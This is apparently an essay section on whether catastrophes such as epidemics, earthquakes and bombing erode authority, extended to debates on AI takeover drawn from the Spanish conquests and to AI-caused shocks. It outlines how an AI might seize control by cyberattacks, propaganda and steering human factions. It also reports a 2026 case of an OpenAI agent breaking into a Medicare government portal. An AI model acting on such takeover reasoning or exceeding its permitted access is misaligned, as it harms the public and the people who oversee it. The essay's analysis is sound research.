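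### Trust in government after Ebola

Surveys can measure trust in government after a modern epidemic, whereas historians of Athens and Mexico have to guess at it. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Ebola and State Legitimacy* (Flückiger, Ludwig and Onder, 2019) compared trust in government authorities in regions with more and less Ebola, and found that trust increased with exposure to the epidemic.

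*How the Ebola crisis affected people's trust in their governments* (Oxford University Press, 2019), the researchers' summary for general readers, reports that trust rose strongly in Guéckédou, the remote part of Guinea where the epidemic began. Trust rose especially in regions where most people belonged to politically excluded ethnic groups, who may have expected little from the capital and been pleasantly surprised. The researchers argue that people were responding to the government's control measures rather than to the disease. Surveys by text message suggested that people in regions with intense transmission valued these measures more. Where the response was ineffective, the epidemic may have reduced trust instead.

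Some behaviour and opinions fit this result. Ruling parties gained more support in the worst-affected regions at the next presidential elections. Da Costa (2023) found that people with more exposure to Ebola were more willing to support taxation for development. The Monkey Cage's *Here’s how the Ebola outbreak shaped citizens’ opinions of Liberia’s government* (2017) reported that two-thirds of people surveyed by Afrobarometer in Liberia were very or somewhat confident that their government had prepared better for a future outbreak.

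Newer studies of Sierra Leone reached different conclusions. Cannonier (2025) matched people exposed to the outbreak with similar people who were not, and estimated that trust in various government bodies fell by 11.6 to 33.6 percent. Cannonier linked the decline to a belief that the government had handled the epidemic and health care badly. *Beyond outbreak zones*, an undergraduate thesis by Lippe (2026), compared chiefdoms before and after the epidemic, found no significant difference between those with more and less Ebola, and concluded that the crisis disrupted political accountability across the country.

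These disagreements are partly about what the comparisons can detect. Suppose 60 percent of people trust the government before an epidemic, and afterwards 50 percent do in the worst-affected districts and 45 percent elsewhere. A comparison between districts would show that exposure raised trust by five percentage points, even though trust had fallen everywhere. If trust had fallen to 45 percent in both places, the comparison would show no effect. It would also show no effect if trust had not changed anywhere, so Lippe's result alone cannot prove a nationwide decline.

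Distrust could also have increased exposure to Ebola. Blair, Morse and Tsai found in *Public health and public trust* that people in Monrovia, the Liberian capital, who distrusted the government were much less likely to take precautions at home. Matching on characteristics such as age and education would not remove this problem, because two otherwise similar people could have had different opinions of the government before the epidemic. Some of the distrust that Cannonier found among exposed people could therefore have preceded their exposure.

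The type of response also mattered. In August 2014 the Liberian government sealed off West Point, a poor district of Monrovia, and soldiers fired on residents who tried to leave. A boy died of his wounds, and the government lifted the quarantine after about ten days. *Epidemics and Conflict* (2022) finds that such blockades increased violence only among groups that already mistrusted the state, whereas new health facilities reduced violence in general. The epidemic's effects on violence lasted for years after it ended.

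Ebola killed about one in 2,000 people in the three countries, a far smaller share than smallpox killed in 1520. Foreign governments and aid organisations also helped pay for and run the response. The Ebola studies are good evidence that people judge authorities by their response to a disease, but much weaker evidence of what happens when a quarter of the population dies and no one knows how to stop it.

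### The political scar

A much larger study found that epidemics can reduce political trust for decades. In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) combined Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries from 2006 to 2018 with records of 47 epidemics and pandemics since 1970. They measured each person's exposure as the average yearly share of the country's population affected by epidemics when that person was aged 18 to 25. Psychologists and political scientists often call these the impressionable years, when people form lasting political attitudes.

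They then compared people in the same country who had been different ages when an epidemic struck, allowing for general differences between age groups, generations and survey years. For the highest exposure in the data, an average of 3.2 percent of the population a year, the estimates were:

| Opinion | Average share who agreed | Change at the highest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the national government | 50% | −5.1 points |
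| Approval of the country's leadership | 51% | −6.2 points |
| Confidence in the honesty of elections | 51% | −7.2 points |

Most people had much less exposure than this. On the same estimate, someone with a tenth of it would be only about half a percentage point less likely to have confidence in the government. However, the effect was up to four times larger at ages 26 to 35 than over a lifetime, and it took about two decades to fade. Epidemics earlier in life had no similar effect.

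The loss of trust was more than twice as large among people whose governments had been weak at the time. The researchers had no data on how those governments had responded to earlier epidemics, so they looked at responses to COVID-19 and found that weaker governments acted more slowly. This supports their view that young people were reacting to a poor response, although a weak government in 1985 need not have behaved like one in 2020. Exposed people also had lower incomes and were less likely to have jobs later in life, which could also have turned them against politicians.

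Most importantly for resistance, people who had lived through an epidemic when young lost confidence in politicians and the health system, but not in other people or most other institutions. They were less likely to vote but more likely to join peaceful demonstrations and sign petitions. Such a society might be harder to govern, but its members could still act together.

The scar is compatible with Flückiger and colleagues' finding. For example, an effective response might raise trust in a badly affected region from 50 to 60 percent. Ten years later, trust might be 57 percent among people who were over 30 during the epidemic and 52 percent among those who were about 20. Researchers comparing the region with others would find that the epidemic increased trust, while those comparing age groups would find that it scarred the young. The global study also includes many governments that responded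 badly, and Eichengreen and colleagues point out that the Ebola effect was stronger where governments had done relatively well.

### Floods, earthquakes and religious leaders

Two studies of the Middle Ages found that natural disasters strengthened religious leaders, the opposite of what we would expect if failed rites discredited priests. In *Revolt on the Nile*, Chaney (2013) used centuries of records of the river's annual flood. A flood that was too low left Egyptian fields dry, and one that was too high could delay sowing. In years of abnormal floods, Egypt's rulers were less likely to replace the chief judge, the country's highest religious authority, and they devoted a larger share of building to religious structures.

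Chaney's explanation is that hungry people were more likely to revolt and the judge was one of the few men who could coordinate them, so the ruler could not risk making an enemy of him. The judge's greater security does not show that people had become more devout, but it does suggest that the bad flood had not destroyed his following, since he could hardly have threatened the ruler without one.

The evidence from Italy is more directly about belief. *Earthquakes, Religion, and Transition to Self-Government in Italian Cities* (Belloc, Drago and Galbiati, 2015) covers 121 cities between 1000 and 1300. Many became communes in this period, with citizens taking over the government from a lord or bishop. The bishop had also held political power in 70 of the cities, and a secular lord had ruled in the other 51. The region had 28 known earthquakes.

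In the first five years after an earthquake, the yearly chance that a bishop's city would become a commune fell by 0.85 percentage points compared with other cities, to about zero. The effect disappeared within ten years. Tremors that people felt but that did no damage also appear to have delayed the move to communes, so the loss of life and property cannot be the whole explanation. After earthquakes, churches were also built and decorated more often in the bishops' cities than in the others.

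Contemporary accounts suggest why. Most people believed that God sent earthquakes in anger, and they wanted to make peace with him immediately, which secular lords could not help them do. The day after an earthquake in 1222, the bishop of Modena led his clergy and citizens in a procession to purify the city. After one in 1117, Milan's archbishop and civic leaders put up two stages for a ceremony to bury the people's vices and revive their virtues.

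The statistical result depends heavily on the 1117 earthquake. The original records place it in 24 of the cities, but the researchers inferred from its geographical spread that it had struck 92. Without this earthquake, the estimated effect falls from 0.85 to 0.26 points and is no longer statistically significant. Popes and emperors were also fighting over the appointment of bishops until 1122, which could have affected politics in the bishops' cities at the time. The study therefore provides only suggestive evidence that earthquakes strengthened bishops.

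Clergy could also appear to succeed more easily after an earthquake than during an epidemic. A major shock lasts seconds or minutes, and the procession comes afterwards. If the ground then stays still, the rite seems to have worked. During an epidemic, priests may perform the same rite many times while people continue to die. When the earth shook repeatedly for eight days in Pistoia in 1293, the citizens held several processions, and the tremors stopped. A smallpox epidemic would still have been getting worse after eight days.

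### Bombing and obedience

During the Second World War, Allied commanders tried to break the German people's will to fight. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) reports the results of postwar interviews with 3,711 civilians in 34 towns. Some of the towns had not been bombed, while one had been hit with almost 50,000 tons of bombs.

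The survey estimated that bombing killed about 305,000 civilians. People in bombed towns were more defeatist, more frightened and more distrustful of their leaders than people elsewhere. They blamed the Nazis for starting the air war and failing to stop the bombers. Official propaganda made this worse by promising new weapons to turn the war around, and about a quarter of civilians thought the propaganda campaign was a swindle. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans considered the war lost, more because of military defeats than bombing.

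Some of these answers may be unreliable, because Germans who spoke to American interviewers in June and July 1945 had obvious reasons to say they had never believed in the Nazis. But the researchers also used captured letters and the regime's secret reports on public opinion, all written before the defeat.

People who had lost faith in their leaders mostly kept doing their jobs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on Europe (1945) found that Germans would have voted to end the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. Yet "by and large workers continued to work", and arms production had tripled under the armaments minister Albert Speer. The Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one in every 1,200 adults for a political or religious offence in 1944. Habit, patriotism and fear of defeat also kept people at work. Weber warned that people can continue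 to obey without much belief.

Heavier bombing did not reduce morale proportionally. Morale differed most between towns with no bombing and towns with a little, and it was no lower in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns of the same size that had much lighter raids. The researchers thought that exhausted people had become apathetic and easier to control. People with the lowest morale had also tended to leave the worst-hit cities, so those left to interview were probably more resilient.

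Repeated attacks did more damage to organisation. Until the autumn of 1944, production in bombed cities usually recovered within a few weeks of a raid. After that, the bombing increased so much that it knocked out the steel industry and disrupted the electricity supply. Civilian behaviour began to endanger the war effort only in the last months, when Germany was also losing territory and heading for certain defeat.

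The political scientist Robert Pape compared more than thirty air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He distinguished punishment, or hurting civilians to make their government give in, from denial, or convincing the government that its military strategy cannot succeed. He found that punishment rarely works, because governments will accept heavy civilian losses for important aims and their people are more likely to be exhausted than to rebel.

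The Netherlands, an apparent exception, surrendered in May 1940 hours after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht, but the Dutch army was already close to defeat. Historians still disagree about why Japan surrendered in 1945. Pape gave more weight to Japan's vulnerability to invasion and the Soviet attack than to the atomic bombs.

### Four conditions for a loss of authority

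These cases suggest four conditions under which a catastrophe is most likely to destroy authority:

1. **The authority claimed control over the harm.** Pericles told the Athenians that the plague was the one event nobody could have foreseen, which gave him some protection. A modern government that runs the health service has less of an excuse.
2. **Its response visibly failed.** Governments seem to have gained trust where they brought Ebola under control, and weak governments lost more of it among the young. The Italian bishops benefited because the ground usually stopped shaking.
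3. **A rival that seemed protected was at hand.** Knighton's king turned back when he heard that Christians were dying too. People who have nowhere better to go may remain loyal to an authority that has disappointed them.
4. **Blows recurred before institutions recovered.** German industry could repair the damage from occasional raids but not from the attacks of 1944–45. A society that loses one leader can appoint another, unless the next disaster kills the successor as well.

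The table scores each case against these conditions. The scores are judgments, and because the conditions come from the same cases, the table can organise the comparison but cannot test the conditions.

| Case | Claimed control | Visible failure | Protected rival | Repeated blows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, from 430 BC | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Pericles punished, then re-elected; the city fought until 404 |
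| Europe, 1347–51 | Yes, the Church | Yes | No | Partly; plague returned from about 1360 | The Church and most states survived |
| West Africa, 2013–16 | Yes | In some places | No | No | Trust rose in some studies and fell in others |
| Egypt, abnormal Nile floods | Partly | Unclear | No | Sometimes | The chief judge became more secure |
| Italian bishops' cities, 1000–1300 | Yes | Rarely | No | Rarely | Bishops probably kept power a few years longer |
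| Germany, 1942–45 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Trust collapsed, but most people obeyed until the last months |
| Central Mexico, 1520–21 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some towns asked Cortés to settle successions; Tenochtitlan fought on |

Germany comes closest to meeting all four conditions, although the Allies count only partly as a protected rival because they were dropping the bombs and did not reach most German towns until 1945. Trust in Germany's leaders did collapse, but terror kept people obedient afterward.

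In 1520, central Mexico fully met two of the conditions and partly met two others. Nahua priests could plead with Tezcatlipoca but not command him, and the epidemic was also killing the Spaniards' allies. However, the invasion came before Tenochtitlan had recovered from the death of Cuitlahuac.

A rival can gain influence without seeming protected from the disease. The Indigenous elders who gained influence after the friars withdrew in 1576 had no special protection, but they were present and willing to help.

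Athens and central Mexico have the same scores, but Athens held out for a quarter of a century after its plague, while Tenochtitlan fell within a year. The most obvious difference is military. Sparta could not starve Athens in 430, because Athenian ships controlled the sea and brought in grain. In the summer of 1521, the Spaniards and their tens of thousands of allies cut off Tenochtitlan's causeways, fresh water and canoe traffic. Its people still held out for more than two months, although anyone who thought resistance hopeless or sinful had reason to stop long before then. Athens surrendered in 404, after Sparta had destroyed its fleet and grain could no longer get through.

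## What have writers on AI takeover inferred from the conquest?

Some AI risk researchers have used the Spanish conquests to judge how large an advantage an AI would need for a takeover, in which it gains control of human society against people's wishes. They disagree mainly about the role of disease. If a few hundred Spaniards won through tactics and diplomacy, an AI with a modest lead over humans might win too, but the conquests are much weaker evidence for this if the Spaniards won mainly because of smallpox.

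### A small force with a modest advantage

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made the case for tactics and diplomacy in 2020, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was responding to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and attacked an empire of several million people. Pizarro reached Peru with 168 soldiers, took the emperor Atahualpa hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

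These men succeeded despite knowing little about the places they attacked and fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him. The conquerors had better technology than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo therefore doubted that technology was the whole explanation. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, although they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He thought the conquest also depended on strategic and diplomatic skill gained from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

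An AI with a similar advantage would not need miraculous weapons to take over. It might use software to pilot drones, attack computer networks, analyse intelligence and write propaganda. It might also advise one human faction against another and end up as the real ruler. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that his essay proved nothing about AI.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that Kokotajlo had mentioned smallpox only once. Barnett cited popular histories by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, and argued that disease was the main reason for the Spanish victories and that technology and strategy contributed relatively little. In Peru, smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and most of the other leaders, and two of his sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived.

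Barnett also pointed to Africa, where Europeans conquered little territory until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases. But malaria also killed Europeans in Africa until they had quinine, so their failure to conquer more might be due to African immunity, their own vulnerability to disease, or both.

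Barnett's most important claim was that a society that loses 90 percent of its people hardly exists as a society, because too few survivors are left to pass on orders or tend the fields. Survivors who know nothing about germs may also blame the gods or each other when they need to organise a defence. This is close to McNeill's argument about demoralization, but it emphasizes coordination more than conversion.

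The dates weaken this argument for Mexico. Barnett wrote that the diseases were already established when Cortés arrived, but smallpox reached the mainland a year after he did, and the losses of 90 percent or more took about a century. Barnett's claim of a historical consensus was also too strong. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a teaching text on why Cortés won, calls European viruses "at least as significant as military technology", which leaves much more room for other causes.

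### The strength calculation

Kokotajlo replied that even a terrible epidemic would change the conclusion only a little. Suppose a small force can take over a region 10,000 times as strong, roughly the ratio of an empire of 5 million to Cortés's 500 men. If disease kills 90 percent of the region's population and its strength falls in proportion, the force still has to defeat a region 1,000 times as strong, which would be remarkable.

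Another commenter took Barnett to mean that strength would fall by 99.9 percent or more, mostly because people could no longer coordinate. That would make the ratio 10 to 1 and the victory much less surprising.

In the effective-strength formula, the deaths alone reduce strength to a tenth of what it was. For strength to fall to a thousandth, willingness multiplied by coordination must also fall to a hundredth of its earlier value. In a city where 90 percent were willing to resist and coordination was 0.8, for example, this would happen if willingness dropped to 9 percent and coordination to 0.08.

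McCaa's estimate for the epidemic of 1520 is much lower, between one tenth and one half of the population. With fewer deaths, the breakdown among survivors has to be even more extreme to produce the same ratio:

| Share who die | Ratio if only population falls | Ratio if willingness × coordination also falls to 0.01 of its earlier value | Fall in willingness × coordination needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
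| 90% | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | To 1/100 |
| 50% | 5,000 to 1 | 50 to 1 | To 1/500 |
| 30% | 7,000 to 1 | 70 to 1 | To 1/700 |
| 10% | 9,000 to 1 | 90 to 1 | To 1/900 |

Willingness and coordination did not fall anywhere near a hundredfold in Tenochtitlan, because a city that weakened could not have held out for more than two months against a siege. According to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*, the Mexica were still winning fights and inflicting heavy casualties during the siege. They sacrificed fifty Spaniards and four horses and displayed the heads on a skull rack, while Cortés kept begging them to surrender.

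A more moderate breakdown is possible. In the earlier example, a city lost 71 percent of its strength, which would correspond to a ratio of about 2,900 to 1. That loss is serious, but it does not explain how 500 men could win.

More importantly, these ratios leave out Cortés's allies. For the final assault in May 1521, Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Depending on which figures are right, the defenders outnumbered the attackers by almost four to one or the attackers outnumbered them by about two and a half to one. These ranges are very rough. HistoryNet notes of an earlier battle that the conquistadors' accounts were self-serving and exaggerated, and contradicted one another.

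Alliances could change the balance more than smallpox did. A town that changed sides both weakened Tenochtitlan and strengthened Cortés, while an epidemic that killed 30 percent of the warriors on both sides would leave the ratio between the native armies unchanged. The Spanish victory is therefore better evidence that a small group can lead a huge coalition than that it can defeat millions of people by itself. Kokotajlo's essay is consistent with this, since it gives diplomacy much of the credit, but the comparison then implies that an AI in Cortés's position would need a great many people to fight for it.

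### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo also questioned whether disease had been necessary for the conquests. Cortés had made his first alliances and taken Moctezuma captive before smallpox came. Europe's states had survived the Black Death without small groups of outsiders taking them over. In Peru, the first epidemic had passed when Pizarro arrived, so the worst of the confusion should have been over.

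The argument from the early alliances is the strongest of these, but it covers only the first part of the war. Cortés lost two-thirds of his men and most of his horses when he fled Tenochtitlan in June 1520, according to the American Historical Association's *An Overview*, and needed months to rebuild his army with native allies. Smallpox killed Cuitlahuac during those months and may well have helped the Spaniards return, though it did not help them enter Mexico in the first place.

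The comparison with the Black Death is less persuasive. Europe's neighbours caught the plague too, so the comparison cannot show that European states could have resisted an immune invader.

In Peru, disease could still help Pizarro years later because Huayna Capac's death had led to a war between his sons over the succession. The disputed succession would have weakened the Incas even if every survivor had fully recovered and nobody had lost faith in the gods.

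Neither plague nor civil war contributed to Afonso's success. Barnett answered that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports, not conquered civilizations, and Kokotajlo's essay also describes the ports as Afonso's goal. The campaign therefore shows that a small force can seize valuable positions without the help of disease, but it is weak evidence that such a force can rule a whole society. Portuguese ships also gave Afonso a military advantage at sea that he could not have used far inland.

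### Predictions about a history book

Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the criticism and added a caveat that the lesson applied "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". Then, in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down some expectations before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of both conquests, and later reported the results. Four of them concerned disease:

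| Prediction | Confidence beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though Prescott gave no totals |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| Some text would show disease helping the Spaniards to keep control, for example by persuading people to convert | 60% | Probably not |
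| Pizarro would have had as good a chance if the population had simply been smaller and a civil war had happened anyway | 70% | Yes |

The second prediction was the most important test of the dispute. If the reading had suggested that Cortés had almost no chance without smallpox, Kokotajlo would have had to concede that disease was essential. The verdict was the opposite because Cortés had effectively ruled from Tenochtitlan for months before the epidemic. The revolt against him followed a Spanish massacre of nobles at a festival, and might not have happened otherwise. Disease also killed leaders in Tlaxcala, and Cuitlahuac's successor seemed just as capable.

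But ten percent is a low threshold. If smallpox raised Cortés's chance of winning from 15 percent to 75 percent, the prediction would be correct and disease would still be the main reason he won. The threshold makes more sense as a warning about AI, since even a 10 percent chance of a takeover would be alarming. Kokotajlo and Barnett could therefore both be right, if Kokotajlo was asking whether a small force could have won without disease and Barnett was asking why Cortés won.

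The third result is the most relevant to legitimacy. Kokotajlo expected to find people who took the epidemic as a reason to convert or submit, but probably found none. This is weak evidence, because Kokotajlo admitted to having possibly forgotten the prediction by that point in the book. Reff's evidence of sick people asking for baptism also comes mostly from Jesuit letters about northern Mexico, a region that a history of Cortés would have little reason to cover.

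One reader called the criteria vague, and another objected to relying on such an old book. The second recommended newer work, including Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, and argued that the word "conquest" was misleading because Cortés and Pizarro had used local allies to destroy two young and unpopular empires, but controlled far less of the population than people imagine. The Spanish had much less success against the Maya, whose political divisions made them harder to defeat, and the Portuguese achieved little in Japan or China. These examples matter because an essay about three successful conquerors can make success look normal.

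In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo replied that a society has lost once it no longer has a realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if they don't yet have full control and the worst consequences take a century to arrive. This definition is reasonable for someone worried about AI, but it is difficult to apply to Mexico because the Tlaxcalans thought in 1521 that they were winning.

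After reading three long histories, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat about chaos and wrote, "My original claims were correct." The dates do show that disease didn't give Cortés his first allies, and the siege rules out a 99.9 percent collapse in Tenochtitlan. But reading more histories can't establish how often Cortés would have won without smallpox, because the war happened only once. The caveat also fits Peru well, where Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war.

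### Kissinger and the Incas

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger described hearing a speaker talk about a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. He wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas when they faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". He did not mention smallpox or Pizarro's tactics.

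Kissinger worried that AI would reach conclusions it could not explain in terms people understood. In his account, the printing press helped reason replace religious doctrine as the main way of making sense of the world, but AI might outdo human reason without offering any explanation to replace it. People could then depend on decisions whose purpose they no longer understood, even without any attempt at conquest or any deaths.

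The Incas are a poor fit for Kissinger's comparison. According to Kokotajlo, they decided fairly early that the Spaniards were ordinary men, although the new weapons probably frightened them. Their worst mistakes came from underestimating Pizarro. They let him through their defences, and Atahualpa's party walked into his ambush unarmed. They knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, while Pizarro had questioned Cortés about it. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of their reinforcements. He understood his enemies well enough by then, but he still could not retake the capital. Kissinger's concern about unexplained decisions does not depend on the comparison, which is one sentence in his essay.

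### More recent comparisons

Later writers have mostly followed Kokotajlo's approach. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* focuses on rivalry between power-seekers. Its comparison assumes that several AIs with different interests compete, that none quickly becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and that some can see their relative strength declining. An AI that saw this decline might have reason to act before it was sure of winning. Cortés took a similar gamble when he marched inland against orders, since success was his best hope of a pardon.

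*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay circulating by January 2026, uses the same three conquests in a catalogue of thirteen ways superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could go wrong. It adds many other takeovers, including the Norman conquest of England and the rise of the British East India Company. The writer produced it with extensive help from AI. Its account of Peru mentions disease only as something that had already weakened the population, and its account of Mexico omits disease entirely.

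The longer list makes it harder to dismiss Cortés as a fluke, but it still includes only people who succeeded. To estimate how often a small, capable group takes over a larger society, a researcher would also have to count the expeditions that failed. The list can show that such takeovers are possible, which may be all some readers need.

Its account of Peru also raises the possibility, which Barnett's objection leaves out, that Atahualpa's legitimacy helped Pizarro. The essay argues that Pizarro turned the empire's own means of coordination into tools for the invaders by capturing Atahualpa. Kokotajlo likewise counted obedience to the captive emperor among the Incas' serious mistakes. Some of those who obeyed may simply have feared that the Spaniards would kill him. But insofar as people obeyed because they thought Atahualpa had a right to command them, a legitimacy crisis would have made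 him less useful as a hostage.

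## Could a shock caused by AI discredit institutions as well as damage them?

An AI system could weaken a government without defeating it if the damage also caused a legitimacy crisis. Past catastrophes were most likely to cause such a crisis when the authority had claimed control over the harm, its response visibly failed, a rival seemed protected, and further shocks came before institutions could recover. Whether a shock caused by AI could meet these conditions depends partly on who or what is behind it.

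A shock caused by AI could be an accident, in which an AI system fails, or makes something else fail, without anyone intending harm. It could also be an attack by criminals or a hostile state using AI as a tool, or an attack by an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. The public may not know at first which of these has happened.

### Who claimed to be in control?

Modern governments claim much more control over digital security than Nahua priests claimed over Tezcatlipoca. In the United States, the federal agency NIST publishes standards for the cryptography that keeps digital information private. People also expect the state to defend hospitals and power grids, although private companies run many of them. An attack by people using AI would therefore meet this condition in most countries.

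A government has a better excuse when a company's product causes the harm, because it can blame the company. That excuse weakens if the government starts to license or inspect AI systems, because the next failure will then look partly like the government's fault.

A failure must also be visible to discredit an institution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Patients whose sepsis it missed would probably never have known that the program had failed. An AI accident like this could do a lot of damage without discrediting anybody until someone investigated it.

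### Do cyberattacks reduce trust in government?

Researchers have for several years studied how cyberattacks affect trust, though most of the attacks did not involve AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*, Miguel Alberto Gomez and Ryan Shandler describe a survey they carried out after a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, in September 2020. The ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, had disabled thirty of its servers. A patient who needed emergency surgery had to go to another city and died soon afterwards.

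About three weeks later, the researchers surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state. They asked which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf, and more than half correctly chose the cyberattack. These people scored about 0.2 points lower than similar people who had not heard of the attack on a six-point scale of confidence that the government and security agencies could prevent future cyberattacks. The margin of error was wide, from almost no difference to nearly 0.4 points.

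Gomez and Shandler explain the result by two emotions. Anger made people rally behind the government, while dread made them doubt that it could protect them. But by their estimates, anger raised confidence by about 0.07 points and dread lowered it by about 0.06, so the two almost cancelled out. Most of the difference must have come from something else. People may have concluded that the government was bad at cybersecurity, or those who follow the news may have trusted the government less to begin with.

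The researchers also call the loss of trust "enduring" and write that 83 percent of respondents reported some reduction. They surveyed people only once, after the attack, so they could not measure how trust had changed or how long any change lasted.

*Trust at Risk* (2024), which also uses a survey of 707 Germans after the Düsseldorf attack, finds that trust was highest among people who lived near the hospital and lowest among those far away. It suggests that distant people had only an abstract and exaggerated idea of the damage. If so, an attack could reduce trust most among people it did not directly affect. By contrast, in a town where everyone had relatives sick with smallpox, it was hard for people to exaggerate the harm.

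*The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti, 2024), however, found in experiments that simulated attacks on critical infrastructure did not reduce trust in the government's ability to protect people in the United States, Britain or Israel. The researchers showed the simulations to about 600 people in each country. In the United States, the simulations increased trust by making people angry. A simulation may frighten people less than a real attack on a nearby hospital, but it let the researchers control who saw the attack.

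An attack could do more political damage if it made people doubt elections. In Beetham's account, voting is one of the public acts through which people consent to be governed. In *Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned participants to watch realistic but fictional news reports about attacks on election systems, attacks on other infrastructure such as the power grid, or a neutral topic.

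Reports of cyberattacks reduced trust in the election, even when the target was the power grid. Two-thirds of Democratic voters, whose candidate had lost, became more sceptical of the result, and many Republicans also remained suspicious. Belief in the accuracy of the count fell by nearly twice as much among people who had voted on digital machines as among those who had voted by post. The article gives few other effect sizes and does not report whether the doubts lasted. But a loss of trust in an election after reports of an attack on the power grid is closer to a legitimacy problem than anything in the Düsseldorf survey.

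The reaction also depends on what people believed beforehand. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, and found that their preconceptions strongly shaped how they interpreted it. A government with a poor reputation could therefore lose more trust than a better-regarded one that handled an identical attack in the same way.

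Most of these studies measure confidence in a government's competence, which is only part of legitimacy. Someone can think the police are bad at catching burglars and still accept that only the police may make arrests. Even if the attack caused the whole difference in Düsseldorf, the effect was only about 4 percent of the scale's length.

### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking into a government website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in September. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese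 reveals* (2026).

The Medicare breach comes closest to an attack by an AI system, although its direct effects were minor. The OpenAI agent may also have compromised three other government systems. Prime Minister Albanese directed his criticism at OpenAI, which had taken months to disclose what had happened (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

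OpenAI apologised and promised to set up an Australian task force to prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). This gave the government someone to blame, much as Wendat headmen could blame the Jesuits. But the government still faced scrutiny. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that reveal delays and worries among officials in Canberra.

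These reactions do not show whether Australians trusted their government less. A poll could help show this if it had asked the same question shortly before and after the announcement. It would also need to separate trust in the government from trust in OpenAI, since people could have become angry with the company and rallied behind the prime minister.

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that officials and companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to rushed fixes for software flaws, and organisations have been hurrying to fix flaws that AI has found.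 AI can therefore contribute to an accident even when no AI system malfunctions.

Millions of people saw the outages, but there was no obvious culprit. Some might have blamed the government for failing to keep planes flying, and others the companies. A change in trust after that week would also be hard to attribute to AI, since AI's part in the outages was at most indirect.

There is no clear evidence that any AI incident has so far lowered a government's legitimacy. Suitable polls might reveal a small effect, but a legitimacy crisis should also change what people do. They might refuse to pay taxes, ignore emergency instructions or follow instructions from someone other than the government. The breach of a statistics portal in Australia did not lead people to do these things.

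### Would people turn to AI companies for protection?

In the Americas, newcomers could look protected because they died from the epidemics at lower rates than Indigenous people. A company could give a similar impression if it knew about a danger before everyone else and seemed able to avoid it. Two AI companies came fairly close to this position in December 2026.

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet in recent months. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose. They did not publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

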